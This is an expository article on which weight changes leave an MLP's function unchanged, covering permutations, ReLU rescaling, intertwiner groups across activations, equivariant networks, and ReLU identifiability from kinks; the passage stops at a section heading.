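# Which weight changes leave an MLP's function unchanged: symmetries of ReLU, GELU, SwiGLU and bilinear layers

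## MLP layers and weight changes that leave the output the same

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a component of neural networks. It multiplies an input vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function (the activation function) to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The designer chooses the activation function, and training sets the entries of the two matrices, which are the MLP's weights.

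Different weights can make an MLP compute exactly the same function. For example, reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their weights, has no effect because the layer's output is a sum over those units. Other changes depend on the activation function, so a change that has no effect in one kind of MLP can change the output of another. Anyone who reads a network's weights to learn what it computes has to know which changes leave the output the same in each kind of layer.

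### A layer as a sum over hidden units

A two-layer MLP has two weight matrices and one hidden layer between them:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b) + d

Here x is the input vector, b and d are vectors of learned constants (biases), and σ is the activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately. Write w_i for row i of W₁, b_i for entry i of b, and o_i for column i of W₂. The same formula then becomes a sum:

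MLP(x) = d + o_1 σ(w_1·x + b_1) + … + o_h σ(w_h·x + b_h)

Each term comes from one hidden unit, also called a neuron. The unit uses its incoming row w_i and bias b_i to compute a single number from the input x, the pre-activation z_i = w_i·x + b_i. It then applies the activation function to z_i, multiplies its outgoing column o_i by the result, and adds the product to the output.

In a transformer, the architecture of current language models, the MLP is half of a repeating block. The model carries one vector x for each token (a word or piece of a word), and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study that reads a small language model's weights directly, gives the block in this form:

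h = x + Attention(LN(x)), then x_next = h + MLP(LN(h))

LN normalizes the vector to a standard scale. Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP works on each token's vector separately. The block adds the MLP's output to the running vector (the residual stream), so each hidden unit contributes a scalar times a fixed column. *Through the Looking Glass* counts units on that basis. The rest of the model uses only the MLP's output, so a weight change that preserves the MLP's function also preserves the function of the whole model.

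### The activation functions and gated layers in use

The table gives one hidden unit's contribution to the output in each of the five kinds of layer. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The last two rows omit biases, as most implementations do.

| Layer | Weights of unit i | Contribution of unit i |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | w_i, b_i, o_i | o_i max(0, z_i) |
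| GELU | w_i, b_i, o_i | o_i z_i Φ(z_i) |
| SiLU | w_i, b_i, o_i | o_i z_i / (1 + e^(−z_i)) |
| SwiGLU | g_i, u_i, o_i | o_i SiLU(g_i·x) (u_i·x) |
| Bilinear | w_i, v_i, o_i | o_i (w_i·x) (v_i·x) |

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The original transformer used it, and its square is used today. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists squared ReLU as the activation in that model's expert layers.

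Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. They derived it as the average result of a random mask that keeps z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise replaces it with zero, which gives zΦ(z). GELU therefore multiplies its input by a factor that increases smoothly with the input, whereas ReLU keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero. According to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, and it became the standard choice for a time. SiLU, also called Swish, replaces Φ with the logistic function, and current language models use it mainly inside SwiGLU.

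SwiGLU is a gated layer. Each unit has two incoming weight rows, a gate row g_i and an up row u_i. The unit multiplies the input by each row, applies SiLU to the gate result, and multiplies that by the up result. Shazeer (2020) proposed SwiGLU and several related layers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. Gated layers have since largely replaced plain ReLU and GELU layers. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated layer and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples, to which *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. According to *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026), Gemma applies GELU to the gate instead. Squared ReLU is also still used. *Training nGPT* (2026) adopted it to stay comparable with the Nemotron 3 architecture, then found that SwiGLU reached a lower training loss, with a gap that grew with scale to 1%.

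A bilinear layer drops the activation function and keeps only the product. In Shazeer's test, with parameters and computation held equal, its log-perplexity on held-out text (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 1.648, against 1.677 for ReLU, 1.679 for GELU and 1.636 for SwiGLU. Each figure comes from one full-length training run. None of the language models named above uses a bilinear layer, but the layer's output is a quadratic polynomial in x, which makes it unusually easy to analyze exactly.

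### Swapping units and doubling weights

Take an MLP with two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no output bias. Each outgoing column is then a single number.

- Unit 1: w_1 = (1, 2), b_1 = −1, o_1 = 4
- Unit 2: w_2 = (−1, 1), b_2 = 2, o_2 = −2

On the input x = (2, 1) the pre-activations are 3 and 1. With ReLU the output is 4·3 − 2·1 = 10.

If we swap the two units, unit 1 has (−1, 1), 2 and −2, and unit 2 has the values that unit 1 had. The output is −2·1 + 4·3, which is still 10. The swap only reorders the sum, so the output stays the same for every input and every activation function. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) gives the general rule that applying the same permutation to the rows of the incoming matrix and the columns of the outgoing matrix leaves the function unchanged, provided that in a gated layer the permutation applies to both the gate and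 up rows.

The swap changes the list of weights but not the function. As points in eight-dimensional space, the original and swapped settings are a distance of 10 apart. The original is only about 5.7 from the setting where every weight is zero, so it is closer to a network that outputs zero for every input than to one that computes the same function.

The other change rescales the weights of one unit. Doubling unit 1's incoming row and bias and halving its outgoing weight gives w_1 = (2, 4), b_1 = −2 and o_1 = 2. On x = (2, 1) the pre-activation rises from 3 to 6, but the unit's contribution stays at 12, since 4·3 = 2·6. On x = (0, 0) the pre-activation moves from −1 to −2, and ReLU returns zero both times. The two settings give the same output on every input because max(0, 2z) = 2 max(0, z) for every z. Any positive factor c works in place of 2 if the outgoing weight is divided by c, because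 ReLU satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every positive c. This property is called positive homogeneity.

GELU does not have this property. If GELU replaces ReLU in the same network, the input x = (0, 1) gives unit 1 a pre-activation of 1.

- Before doubling, unit 1 contributes 4·GELU(1) = 4 × 0.8413 ≈ 3.37.
- After doubling, it contributes 2·GELU(2) = 2 × 1.9545 ≈ 3.91.

Unit 2 contributes the same amount in both cases, so the network's output changes by about 0.54. This one input shows that the weight change does not preserve the function. For this reason, *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) leaves the GELU pair of matrices out of its list of rescalable pairs and includes SwiGLU only for the up row and the outgoing column, in which the output is linear.

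The discrepancy arises because half of GELU(2z) is zΦ(2z), whereas GELU(z) is zΦ(z). Doubling therefore replaces the activation with one whose Gaussian is half as wide. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that GELU turns into ReLU as the width goes to zero, so doubling moves a GELU unit closer to a ReLU unit. The original and doubled units hardly differ at large pre-activations. At x = (2, 1), where z = 3, unit 1 contributes 11.98 before doubling and 12.00 after it, so a check on a few such inputs could easily miss the failure.

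### Group, orbit, invariant, identifiability

A weight change is function-preserving if it leaves the network's output the same on every input. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) distinguish this from weaker conditions, such as preserving only the training loss or only the outputs on a particular batch of data. For instance, if a ReLU unit is off on all the training data, changing its outgoing column doesn't affect the training loss, but it may change the output on another input that switches the unit on.

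Function-preserving changes of a given kind form a group. A group is a set of operations with a rule for combining them, where combination is associative, one operation does nothing, and every operation has an inverse. For example, doubling a unit and then tripling it rescales it by six, rescaling by one does nothing, and halving undoes doubling. Swapping two units twice restores the original. The order of operations can matter. Doubling the unit in position 1 and then swapping it with another unit gives a different result from swapping them first and then doubling whichever unit is now in position 1.

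The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that can be reached from it by applying elements of the group. For the small network with GELU, exchanging the two hidden units gives an orbit of two points. With ReLU, each unit also has its own free positive scaling factor, so the orbit is two separate two-dimensional surfaces in weight space. Real layers have far larger orbits. The model in Shazeer's experiments had 3,072 hidden units in each plain MLP, and the number of ways to order them has more than 9,000 digits.

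An invariant is a quantity that has the same value at every point of an orbit. In the doubling example, the incoming row changes from (1, 2) to (2, 4) and the outgoing weight changes from 4 to 2, but their product is (4, 8) both times. The product is therefore invariant under rescaling, although neither factor is. Whether a quantity is invariant depends on the group. For example, the sorted list of the lengths of all incoming rows does not change when units are exchanged, but it does change when a single unit is rescaled.

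Showing that each of these changes preserves the function takes a line of algebra, but showing that there are no others is harder. Weights are identifiable up to a group if, for every function the network can compute, the group connects all the weight settings that compute it. Proving that a list of changes is complete in this sense takes a theorem, and such theorems usually have exceptions. For example, if a unit's outgoing column is zero, its incoming row can be anything. Zhao and colleagues give another example, a single ReLU unit with one input. The unit computes the constant function zero when its weight and bias are both 0, and also when its weight is 0 and its bias is −1, but no rescaling turns a bias of 0 into −1.

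Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, credits Hecht-Nielsen (1990) with starting the search for weight changes that preserve a network's function, by observing that permuting hidden units does so. Sussmann (1992) then proved that two non-reducible networks with one hidden layer of tanh units compute the same function only if exchanges and sign flips of units turn one into the other. A network is reducible if a smaller network could compute the same function. Sign flips preserve the function because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* determined the structure of the group that these exchanges and flips form.

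Sussmann's theorem does not carry over to the layers in the table. Flipping all the signs of unit 1 in the ReLU example reduces its contribution at x = (2, 1) from 12 to 0. The symmetries therefore have to be worked out separately for each activation function. The reducible exceptions occupy a negligible share of weight space, but they may deserve more attention than this suggests because, as Farrugia-Roberts points out, training does not pick weights at random and may favour simpler solutions.

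### Consequences for reading weights

A quantity that can change while the function stays fixed cannot describe what the network computes. Suppose someone ranks the hidden units of the ReLU example by the length of their incoming rows, assuming that long rows mark important units. Unit 1 ranks first, with length 2.24 to unit 2's 1.41. Multiplying unit 2's incoming row and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten raises its row length to 14.1, which reverses the ranking but leaves the function unchanged. In a GELU network, the same rescaling would change the output, so this objection does not apply and row lengths can carry information about the function. They may still be a poor measure of importance, but showing that would need a different argument.

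Gradients can also change when the output does not, which is a weakness in methods that use gradient size to judge which parts of a network matter. A gradient measures how fast the output changes with a small change in each weight. At x = (2, 1), doubling unit 1 raises the gradient on its outgoing weight from 3 to 6 and lowers the gradient on its incoming row from (8, 4) to (4, 2). *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) derives the same opposite scaling for the up row and outgoing column of a SwiGLU unit. It concludes that a unit's gradient norms and the thresholds at which training caps them need not stay the same.

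Whether it makes sense to study a single hidden unit also depends on the activation. Without an activation, the layer computes W₂W₁x, and for any invertible matrix A the weights AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ give the same result, so invertible mixtures of the hidden units could equally well be called the units. A nonlinear activation prevents most such mixing. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "intertwiner group" for the invertible matrices A whose effect a change to W₂ can still undo.

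Godfrey and colleagues also looked for signs of this in image classifiers, where earlier work had found that individual neurons match human concepts more often than random combinations of neurons do. They saw the same difference in a standard ResNet-50, which uses ReLU activations, but not in a modified version or in another model, both of which lacked an activation function at the layer outputs examined. They suggest that this result may justify studying individual neurons, but only in layers with suitable activations. The study tested only a few vision models, and the outputs it examined are not the hidden layer of a transformer's MLP.

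## The intertwiner group and its reduction to a single unit

Suppose we replace W₁ and b in a two-layer MLP by AW₁ and Ab for some invertible matrix A. The vector of pre-activations changes from z = W₁x + b to Az, so W₂ receives σ(Az) instead of σ(z). If σ(Az) is always the same invertible linear function of σ(z), we can cancel the change by adjusting W₂. Godfrey and colleagues define the intertwiner group of σ, for a layer with h hidden units, as the set of matrices A for which this works:

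G_σ = { invertible A : some invertible B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z in ℝʰ }

The matrix B is the compensating map of A, and it can differ from A. For example, if σ squares each coordinate and A doubles each coordinate, then B multiplies each coordinate by four.

These matrices form a group. If B₁ compensates for A₁ and B₂ for A₂, then σ(A₁A₂z) = B₁σ(A₂z) = B₁B₂σ(z), so B₁B₂ compensates for A₁A₂. Replacing z with A⁻¹z in the defining equation shows that B⁻¹ compensates for A⁻¹. Every permutation matrix belongs to the group whatever σ is, and is its own compensating map.

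### Computing the compensating map

A few test inputs are enough to find B. Let e_j be the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Then Ae_j is column j of A, and the defining equation at z = e_j equates σ of that column with Bσ(e_j). Writing these h equations side by side gives σ(A) = Bσ(I), where I is the identity matrix and σ acts on every entry. If σ(I) is invertible, it follows that

B = φ(A) = σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹

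The matrix σ(I) has σ(1) on its diagonal and σ(0) everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are σ(1) + (h − 1)σ(0) and σ(1) − σ(0), so it is invertible unless one of these is zero. For ReLU, σ(I) = I, so φ(A) applies ReLU to each entry of A.

The formula requires σ(I) to be invertible because otherwise the test inputs may not determine B. For example, if σ(z) = z² − z, then σ(0) = σ(1) = 0, so σ(I) is the zero matrix and σ(A) = Bσ(I) is zero for every B. Testing on 2e_j instead of e_j solves the problem, since σ(2I) = 2I is invertible.

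The formula also returns a matrix for many A that are not in the group, so its result still needs checking. Let A have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let σ be ReLU. The entries of A are nonnegative, so φ(A) = A. σ(Az) and φ(A)σ(z) are equal whenever z has no negative entries; at z = (1, 2), for example, both are (3, 2). But at z = (1, −1), σ(Az) is (0, 0) and φ(A)σ(z) is (1, 0), so A is not in ReLU's group.

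### Carrying the change through a deep network

Consider a network with two hidden layers, W₃σ(W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃, and choose a matrix from the group for each of them, A₁ and A₂. The new weights are:

- A₁W₁ and A₁b₁ in the first layer
- A₂W₂φ(A₁)⁻¹ and A₂b₂ in the second
- W₃φ(A₂)⁻¹ and b₃ in the last

Let a₁ and a₂ be the original activations of the two hidden layers. The first hidden layer now produces σ(A₁(W₁x + b₁)), which equals φ(A₁)a₁. The factor φ(A₁)⁻¹ in the next matrix cancels φ(A₁), leaving the pre-activation A₂(W₂a₁ + b₂). Applying σ gives φ(A₂)a₂, and the last matrix cancels φ(A₂) in the same way, so the output is the same for every x. Godfrey and colleagues prove the general case by induction on depth. In the earlier ReLU example, doubling unit 1 corresponds to A = diag(2, 1), and φ(A)⁻¹ = diag(1/2, 1) halves its outgoing weight.

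They also checked whether training finds such a correction unaided. They trained small convolutional networks on the image dataset CIFAR-10, then applied to one layer either a random element of ReLU's group or a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). They froze the network up to that layer and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. Accuracy dropped much less with the group elements than with the orthogonal matrices. This fits the algebra, since the later layers could cancel a group element exactly by learning φ(A)⁻¹, but no matrix they could learn would cancel a random rotation on all inputs.

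Residual connections restrict the choice of matrices. A residual block adds its output to its input, so the sum changes by a single matrix only if the input and output both change by that matrix. For ReLU networks whose blocks end in an activation, Godfrey and colleagues show that using the same matrix wherever blocks join preserves the function. Layers inside a block can still have their own matrices. In a transformer's MLP, W₂ cancels the change before the addition, so the residual connection does not restrict A.

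Batch normalization before the activation, by contrast, gives the network function-preserving changes beyond those in the intertwiner group. It divides each coordinate by its spread over a batch of inputs, so multiplying any incoming row by a positive number doesn't change the layer's output, even if no later weight is adjusted.

### Why A has one nonzero entry in each row

Godfrey and colleagues' main theorem is that if σ is continuous, differentiable except at finitely many points, and not affine (not of the form mz + c), then every A in its group is monomial, with exactly one nonzero entry in each row and each column. Such a matrix is a permutation matrix times an invertible diagonal matrix, so it can reorder hidden units and multiply each by a number, but it cannot mix them.

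The proof starts with row i of σ(Az) = Bσ(z):

σ(a_i1 z_1 + … + a_ih z_h) = b_i1 σ(z_1) + … + b_ih σ(z_h)

Differentiating with respect to z_j gives

a_ij σ′((Az)_i) = b_ij σ′(z_j)

wherever both derivatives exist. Now suppose that row i has two nonzero entries, a_ij and a_ik. Hold z_j at a value where σ′ is not zero, and vary z_k. The right-hand side depends only on z_j, so it stays constant. On the left, (Az)_i runs over the whole real line because a_ik is not zero. Hence σ′ has the same value wherever it exists, and the continuous function σ is a straight line. That contradicts the assumption, so each row of A has only one nonzero entry. These entries must lie in different columns, since otherwise some column would be all zeros and A would not be invertible.

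The paper states the theorem for "non-linear" σ, but the proof needs σ to be non-affine. The function σ(z) = z + 1 is not linear in the strict sense, and its group contains every invertible matrix whose rows each sum to 1. One such matrix, with rows (2, −1) and (0, 1), mixes units.

The derivative equation also determines where B can have nonzero entries. If a_ij is zero, then b_ij σ′(z_j) is zero for every z_j, and so b_ij is zero. A diagonal A therefore has a diagonal B, and the vector equation splits into h separate equations of the form

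σ(λz) = μσ(z) for every number z

with λ and μ both nonzero. Permutations always work, so solving this equation for a single unit gives the whole group. A layer with thousands of units needs no further calculation.

The same equation arises in some fine-tuning methods, which multiply each hidden activation by a learned factor. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, a technical report written with an AI model, observe that the activation function determines whether this factor can be folded into the preceding weights. A factor μ on a unit's output can move to its incoming row and bias only if some λ satisfies σ(λz) = μσ(z) for all z. W₂ can absorb μ with any activation function.

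### Solving the equation for common activations

At z = 0 the equation becomes σ(0) = μσ(0), so μ must be 1 unless σ(0) = 0. The sigmoid, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), has s(0) = 1/2, so μ = 1 and s(λz) = s(z). Since the sigmoid never takes the same value twice, λ = 1. Its intertwiner group therefore consists only of permutations. The same argument works for softplus, log(1 + e^z).

The Gaussian e^(−z²/2) is also nonzero at 0, so again μ = 1. But σ(λz) = σ(z) holds when λ² = 1, so λ can be −1 as well as 1. Flipping the sign of a Gaussian unit's incoming row and bias therefore doesn't change its activation, and the outgoing column can stay the same.

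For tanh, which is 0 at 0, we can compare slopes instead. The slopes of tanh(λz) and μ tanh(z) at 0 are λ and μ, so λ = μ. As z grows, tanh(z) and tanh(λz) both approach 1 in absolute value, so μ is 1 or −1. Both values work because tanh is odd, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z). The sign flip therefore also negates the outgoing column.

Leaky ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small positive number s. Any positive λ works, with μ = λ. If λ is negative, z = 1 gives μ = sλ and z = −1 gives μ = λ/s, so a negative λ is possible only if s² = 1. The value s = 1 gives the identity function, the exception that Godfrey and colleagues note in their table. Allowing negative s adds s = −1, which gives the absolute value. Both functions' groups include negative factors. Ordinary ReLU has s = 0, so a negative λ would force μ = 0 and B would not be invertible.

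The identity activation is affine, so the theorem does not apply to it. Every invertible A works, with B = A.

| Activation | λ for one unit | μ | Intertwiner group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | – | – | All invertible matrices |
| Sigmoid, softplus, GELU, SiLU | 1 | 1 | Permutations |
| Tanh | 1 or −1 | λ | Signed permutations |
| Gaussian | 1 or −1 | 1 | Signed permutations |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU (0 < s < 1) | Any positive number | λ | Monomial matrices with positive entries |
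| Absolute value | Any nonzero number | abs(λ) | All monomial matrices |
| z^d, for a whole number d ≥ 2 | Any nonzero number | λ^d | All monomial matrices |

A signed permutation is a monomial matrix whose nonzero entries are all 1 or −1. Tanh and the Gaussian have the same intertwiner group, but their compensating maps differ, so A alone does not determine the correct update to W₂.

With 3,072 hidden units, the intertwiner group of the identity activation has about 9.4 million continuous degrees of freedom, ReLU's has 3,072, and tanh's has none because its elements are isolated points.

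Published descriptions of the groups are sometimes less precise than the table. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) lists the signed permutations for tanh but only the permutations for leaky ReLU, leaving out positive rescaling. García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, describe the groups of ReLU, GELU and sigmoid together as products of permutation and diagonal matrices. That is correct, but for GELU and sigmoid the diagonal matrix is always the identity. They use this description to motivate normalizing each coordinate before comparing two networks, which removes differences in scale. The normalization improved results in their language experiments, but the intertwiner group justifies it only for activations like ReLU.

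### Function-preserving changes that need a shift

The definition allows only linear maps before and after σ, but most MLPs in the theoretical literature have biases, which can also absorb constants. This gives the sigmoid an extra symmetry. Because s(−z) = 1 − s(z), a unit's contribution o s(z) equals o − o s(−z). We can therefore flip the signs of the unit's incoming row, bias and outgoing column without changing the function, provided that we add the old outgoing column o to the output bias. With o = 4 and z = 1, the unit contributes 2.92 before the flip and −1.08 after it, and adding 4 to the output bias restores the total to 2.92.

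The sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh, s(z) = (1 + tanh(z/2))/2, so networks with biases can compute the same functions with either. But sign flips belong to tanh's intertwiner group and not to the sigmoid's, because tanh's values are centered on 0 and the sigmoid's on 1/2. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, call a function "constant-odd" if it is a constant plus an odd function, which covers both. Their networks have no output bias, but a hidden unit whose incoming row is zero can supply the constant instead.

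An activation can also have a symmetry that involves shifting its input. For example, z² + z has the same value at z and at −1 − z, so negating the incoming row and replacing the bias b_i with −1 − b_i leaves the function unchanged, with no change to the outgoing column. The linear definition excludes this symmetry because λ²z² + λz is a multiple of z² + z only when λ = 1.

An affine version of the definition covers both examples. It consists of the pairs of an invertible matrix A and a vector a for which some invertible B and vector β satisfy

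σ(Az + a) = Bσ(z) + β for every z in ℝʰ

The corresponding weight change replaces W₁ by AW₁, b by Ab + a, W₂ by W₂B⁻¹ and the output bias d by d − W₂B⁻¹β. For a single sigmoid unit, the flip has A = −1, a = 0, B = −1 and β = 1.

The proof that A is monomial carries over almost unchanged, because differentiation removes β, while α only shifts the point where we evaluate σ′. This leaves an equation for one unit, σ(λz + α) = μσ(z) + β, where α and β are now numbers.

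The extra freedom gives some functions a continuous family of symmetries. The function z² + z equals (z + 1/2)² − 1/4, a shifted copy of the square, so every nonzero λ works with α = (λ − 1)/2. Under the linear definition, this function had only permutations. The exponential also gains a continuous family because e^(z + α) = e^α e^z, so raising the bias by α and dividing the outgoing column by e^α preserves the network's function. ReLU and tanh gain no symmetries. ReLU's corner and tanh's steepest point must stay at zero, so α is zero, and then β is too.

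Neither definition captures every function-preserving change of a particular network. To belong to the group, A has to work for every vector z in ℝʰ, but W₁x + b reaches only a small part of that space because a transformer's hidden layer is usually several times wider than its input. Particular weights may also allow other changes. For example, if two units have the same incoming row and bias, we can move any part of one unit's outgoing column to the other. The monomial theorem does not rule out such changes, because they depend on the particular weights as well as on σ.

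### The same algebra in equivariant networks

The equation σ(Az) = Bσ(z) also appears in work on equivariant networks, where transforming the input, for instance by rotating it, transforms the output in a corresponding way. Designers build each layer to respect the transformation, so the activation has to commute with the matrices that represent it. Wood and Shawe-Taylor (1996) classified which activations and matrices are compatible, but only for finite groups and a restricted set of activations. *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (Pacini, Dong and colleagues, 2024) extended the classification to infinite groups and to all continuous activations that act on each coordinate separately.

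Their condition is σ(Mz) = Mσ(z), with the same matrix on both sides. Leaving aside affine functions, they find five pairings:

- All continuous functions commute with permutation matrices.
- Odd functions also commute with signed permutations.
- Functions that are linear on each side of zero, such as ReLU, commute with monomial matrices whose nonzero entries are positive.
- Functions with σ(bz) = bσ(z) for one particular b > 1 commute with monomial matrices whose nonzero entries are powers of b.
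- Functions that are odd and also have this scaling property commute with monomial matrices whose nonzero entries are powers of b or their negatives.

The activation z(2 + sin(2π log₂ abs(z))), with value 0 at z = 0, illustrates the last pairing. Doubling a unit's incoming row and bias and halving its outgoing column preserves the MLP's function, but tripling the row and bias and dividing the column by 3 doesn't.

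The list is short because the positive factors λ with σ(λz) = λσ(z) form a group under multiplication. Such a group contains only 1, consists of the integer powers of a single number, or has members arbitrarily close to every positive number. In the last case, continuity extends the equation to every positive factor, so σ is linear on each side of zero. A continuous activation therefore cannot allow rescaling by, for example, all factors between 1/2 and 2 and no others.

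This condition is narrower than the intertwiner definition because it requires the same matrix on both sides. It excludes the Gaussian's sign flip, where A = −1 but B = 1, and the rescaling of z², where B = A² for a single unit. A designer of equivariant networks may have good reason to use one matrix throughout, but someone asking when two sets of weights compute the same function would miss equivalences under this restriction.

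Pacini and colleagues conclude that if a network has non-affine coordinatewise activations and is exactly equivariant to rotations, its hidden features must stay the same when the input rotates. The features can't respond to a rotation by permuting or changing sign, because a rotation can grow continuously from no rotation, whereas permutations and signed permutations are isolated from one another. Positive rescaling is continuous, but repeating it makes some entries grow without limit, which rotations never do. Such a network can classify an object whatever its orientation, but it cannot produce an output that turns with the object. The result covers exact equivariance with finitely many features, and approximately equivariant networks can avoid it.

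### Activations with larger groups

A designer can get a larger group by giving up applying σ to each coordinate separately. Fu and Cohen (2024), in *Conic Activation Functions*, start from the fact that ReLU moves each vector to the nearest point of the positive orthant, the set of vectors with no negative coordinates. A distance-preserving linear map that sends this set onto itself therefore commutes with ReLU, and the only such maps are permutations. Fu and Cohen replace the orthant with a Lorentz cone, the set of vectors whose component along a chosen axis is at least as long as the part perpendicular to it. Any rotation or reflection that keeps the axis in place preserves the cone.

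In a related description of the method, Fu and Cohen project vectors onto the cone in the direction of its axis rather than to the nearest point. This projection depends only on the axis and the distance from it, so it has the same symmetry. For a layer of width C with a single cone, they give the symmetry group as O(C − 1), the rotations and reflections of a space with C − 1 dimensions. They report that versions with low-dimensional cones outperformed ReLU in several kinds of model, including MLPs and transformers. They write that coordinatewise activations restrict a network's symmetry to permutations, but this omits ReLU's rescalings and tanh's sign flips.

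*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) goes further and uses activations that commute with every rotation and reflection. Such a function σ can only multiply a vector by a number, possibly negative, that depends on the vector's length. This is because σ commutes with the map that keeps z fixed and reverses every direction perpendicular to z. That map must therefore keep σ(z) fixed too, so σ(z) lies along z. One example multiplies z by tanh(‖z‖)/‖z‖, where ‖z‖ is the length of z. In a layer with such an activation, W₂ can undo any rotation of the hidden coordinates, so the choice of which directions to call hidden units is arbitrary, much as it is in a layer without an activation.

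## ReLU: permutations and positive rescaling

ReLU's intertwiner group consists of all products of a permutation matrix and a diagonal matrix with positive entries. It excludes negative factors because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, and rescaling a unit's outgoing column cannot produce the linear term −z, although several units together can sometimes produce it.

For a layer with h hidden units, the group has h! separate pieces, one for each ordering of the units, and each piece has h dimensions, one free scale per hidden unit. In a deep network every hidden unit in every layer has its own scale. If the layer widths are n_0, …, n_(L+1), from input to output, the network has n_ℓ(n_(ℓ−1) + 1) weights and biases in layer ℓ. Subtracting one dimension for each hidden unit leaves

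n_1 n_0 + n_2 n_1 + … + n_(L+1) n_L + n_(L+1)

which is the number of weights plus the number of output biases.

Godfrey and colleagues also describe the group geometrically, as the invertible matrices that permute the h rays from the origin along the positive coordinate axes. They prove that any finite set of rays the group maps to itself contains only rays along coordinate axes. A ray with more than one nonzero coordinate can't belong to such a set, because rescaling one coordinate by different factors sends the ray to infinitely many others. The ReLU group therefore distinguishes the directions of individual hidden units from all mixtures of them.

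### Quantities that rescaling leaves unchanged

Rescaling unit i by a positive factor leaves the following unchanged:

- the direction of the incoming row, w_i/‖w_i‖
- the hyperplane w_i·x + b_i = 0 where the unit switches on, and the side on which it is active
- the vector ‖w_i‖o_i
- the matrix o_i w_iᵀ and the vector b_i o_i

Permutations reorder the units, so for a whole layer only the unordered collection of these quantities is invariant. The individual lengths of w_i and o_i are not invariant, and training determines their relative size.

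The first three items determine a unit up to its scale, provided w_i is not zero. The last item does not, because it also stays the same when w_i, b_i and o_i all change sign. That sign change can alter a ReLU network's output, as in the earlier two-unit example. Anyone comparing units by the matrix o_i w_iᵀ therefore also has to check which side each unit is active on.

For deeper networks, the products of weights along paths play the same role. A path starts at an input coordinate or at a hidden unit's bias, passes through one unit in each later hidden layer, and ends at an output. Rescaling a unit multiplies the path's incoming weight by c and divides its outgoing weight by c, so the path's product doesn't change. If we know which units are active on an input, we can compute the output, apart from the output bias, from these products alone. Each path whose units are all active adds its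 product times its input coordinate, or just its product if it starts at a bias.

According to *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026), Stock and Gribonval (2023) described ReLU networks using such paths and derived conditions for local identifiability from this description. Local identifiability concerns only nearby weights with the same function. For networks with one hidden layer, the conditions are necessary and sufficient.

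### Recovering weights from kinks

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, and the places where its slope changes carry information about the weights. The two-unit example computes

f(x) = 4 ReLU(x_1 + 2x_2 − 1) − 2 ReLU(−x_1 + x_2 + 2)

This function has kinks only along the lines x_1 + 2x_2 = 1 and x_1 − x_2 = 2. Crossing the first line at a right angle changes the slope by ‖w_1‖o_1 = 4√5 ≈ 8.94, and crossing the second at a right angle changes it by ‖w_2‖o_2 = −2√2 ≈ −2.83. The kinks therefore determine each unit's hyperplane and the vector ‖w_i‖o_i.

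The kinks do not show which side each unit is active on, because 4 ReLU(−z) has the same kink as 4 ReLU(z). The rest of f determines this. Reversing unit 1 would add −4x_1 − 8x_2 + 4 to f, reversing unit 2 would add −2x_1 + 2x_2 + 4, and reversing both would add −6x_1 − 6x_2 + 8. None of these is constant, so even an output bias could not cancel the change. Any network with two hidden units that computes f therefore has these weights, up to the order and scale of the units.

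For generic weights, permutations and positive rescalings are the only weight changes that preserve the function of a ReLU MLP with one hidden layer of any width, provided the input can be any vector. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) attributes this result to Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu (2020).

A second hidden layer makes the geometry more complicated. Consider

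f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x_1) + 2 ReLU(x_2) − 2)

The second-layer unit switches on at the boundary where ReLU(x_1) + 2 ReLU(x_2) = 2. For negative x_1, this boundary follows the horizontal line x_2 = 1. It then follows the line x_1 + 2x_2 = 2 from (0, 1) to (2, 0), and continues straight down along x_1 = 2. It bends wherever it crosses a line on which a first-layer unit switches. Such a boundary is called a bent hyperplane.

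Where two kinks cross, the one that stays straight belongs to the earlier layer, so the bends show which layer each kink comes from. We can also use the bends to find the weights between layers. At (0, 1), the gradient of the second unit's pre-activation changes from (0, 2) to (1, 2). The difference, (1, 0), is the first-layer unit's incoming row multiplied by the weight connecting the two units. The kinks determine these gradients only up to a common scale, which positive rescaling can change without changing the network's function.

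However, a later layer can hide some kinks. The second-layer unit is off on the inner side of the bent line, so f is zero there and the line x_1 = 0 produces a kink only above x_2 = 1. If enough of the kinks are hidden, the function may not determine the weights.

### Theorems for deep networks

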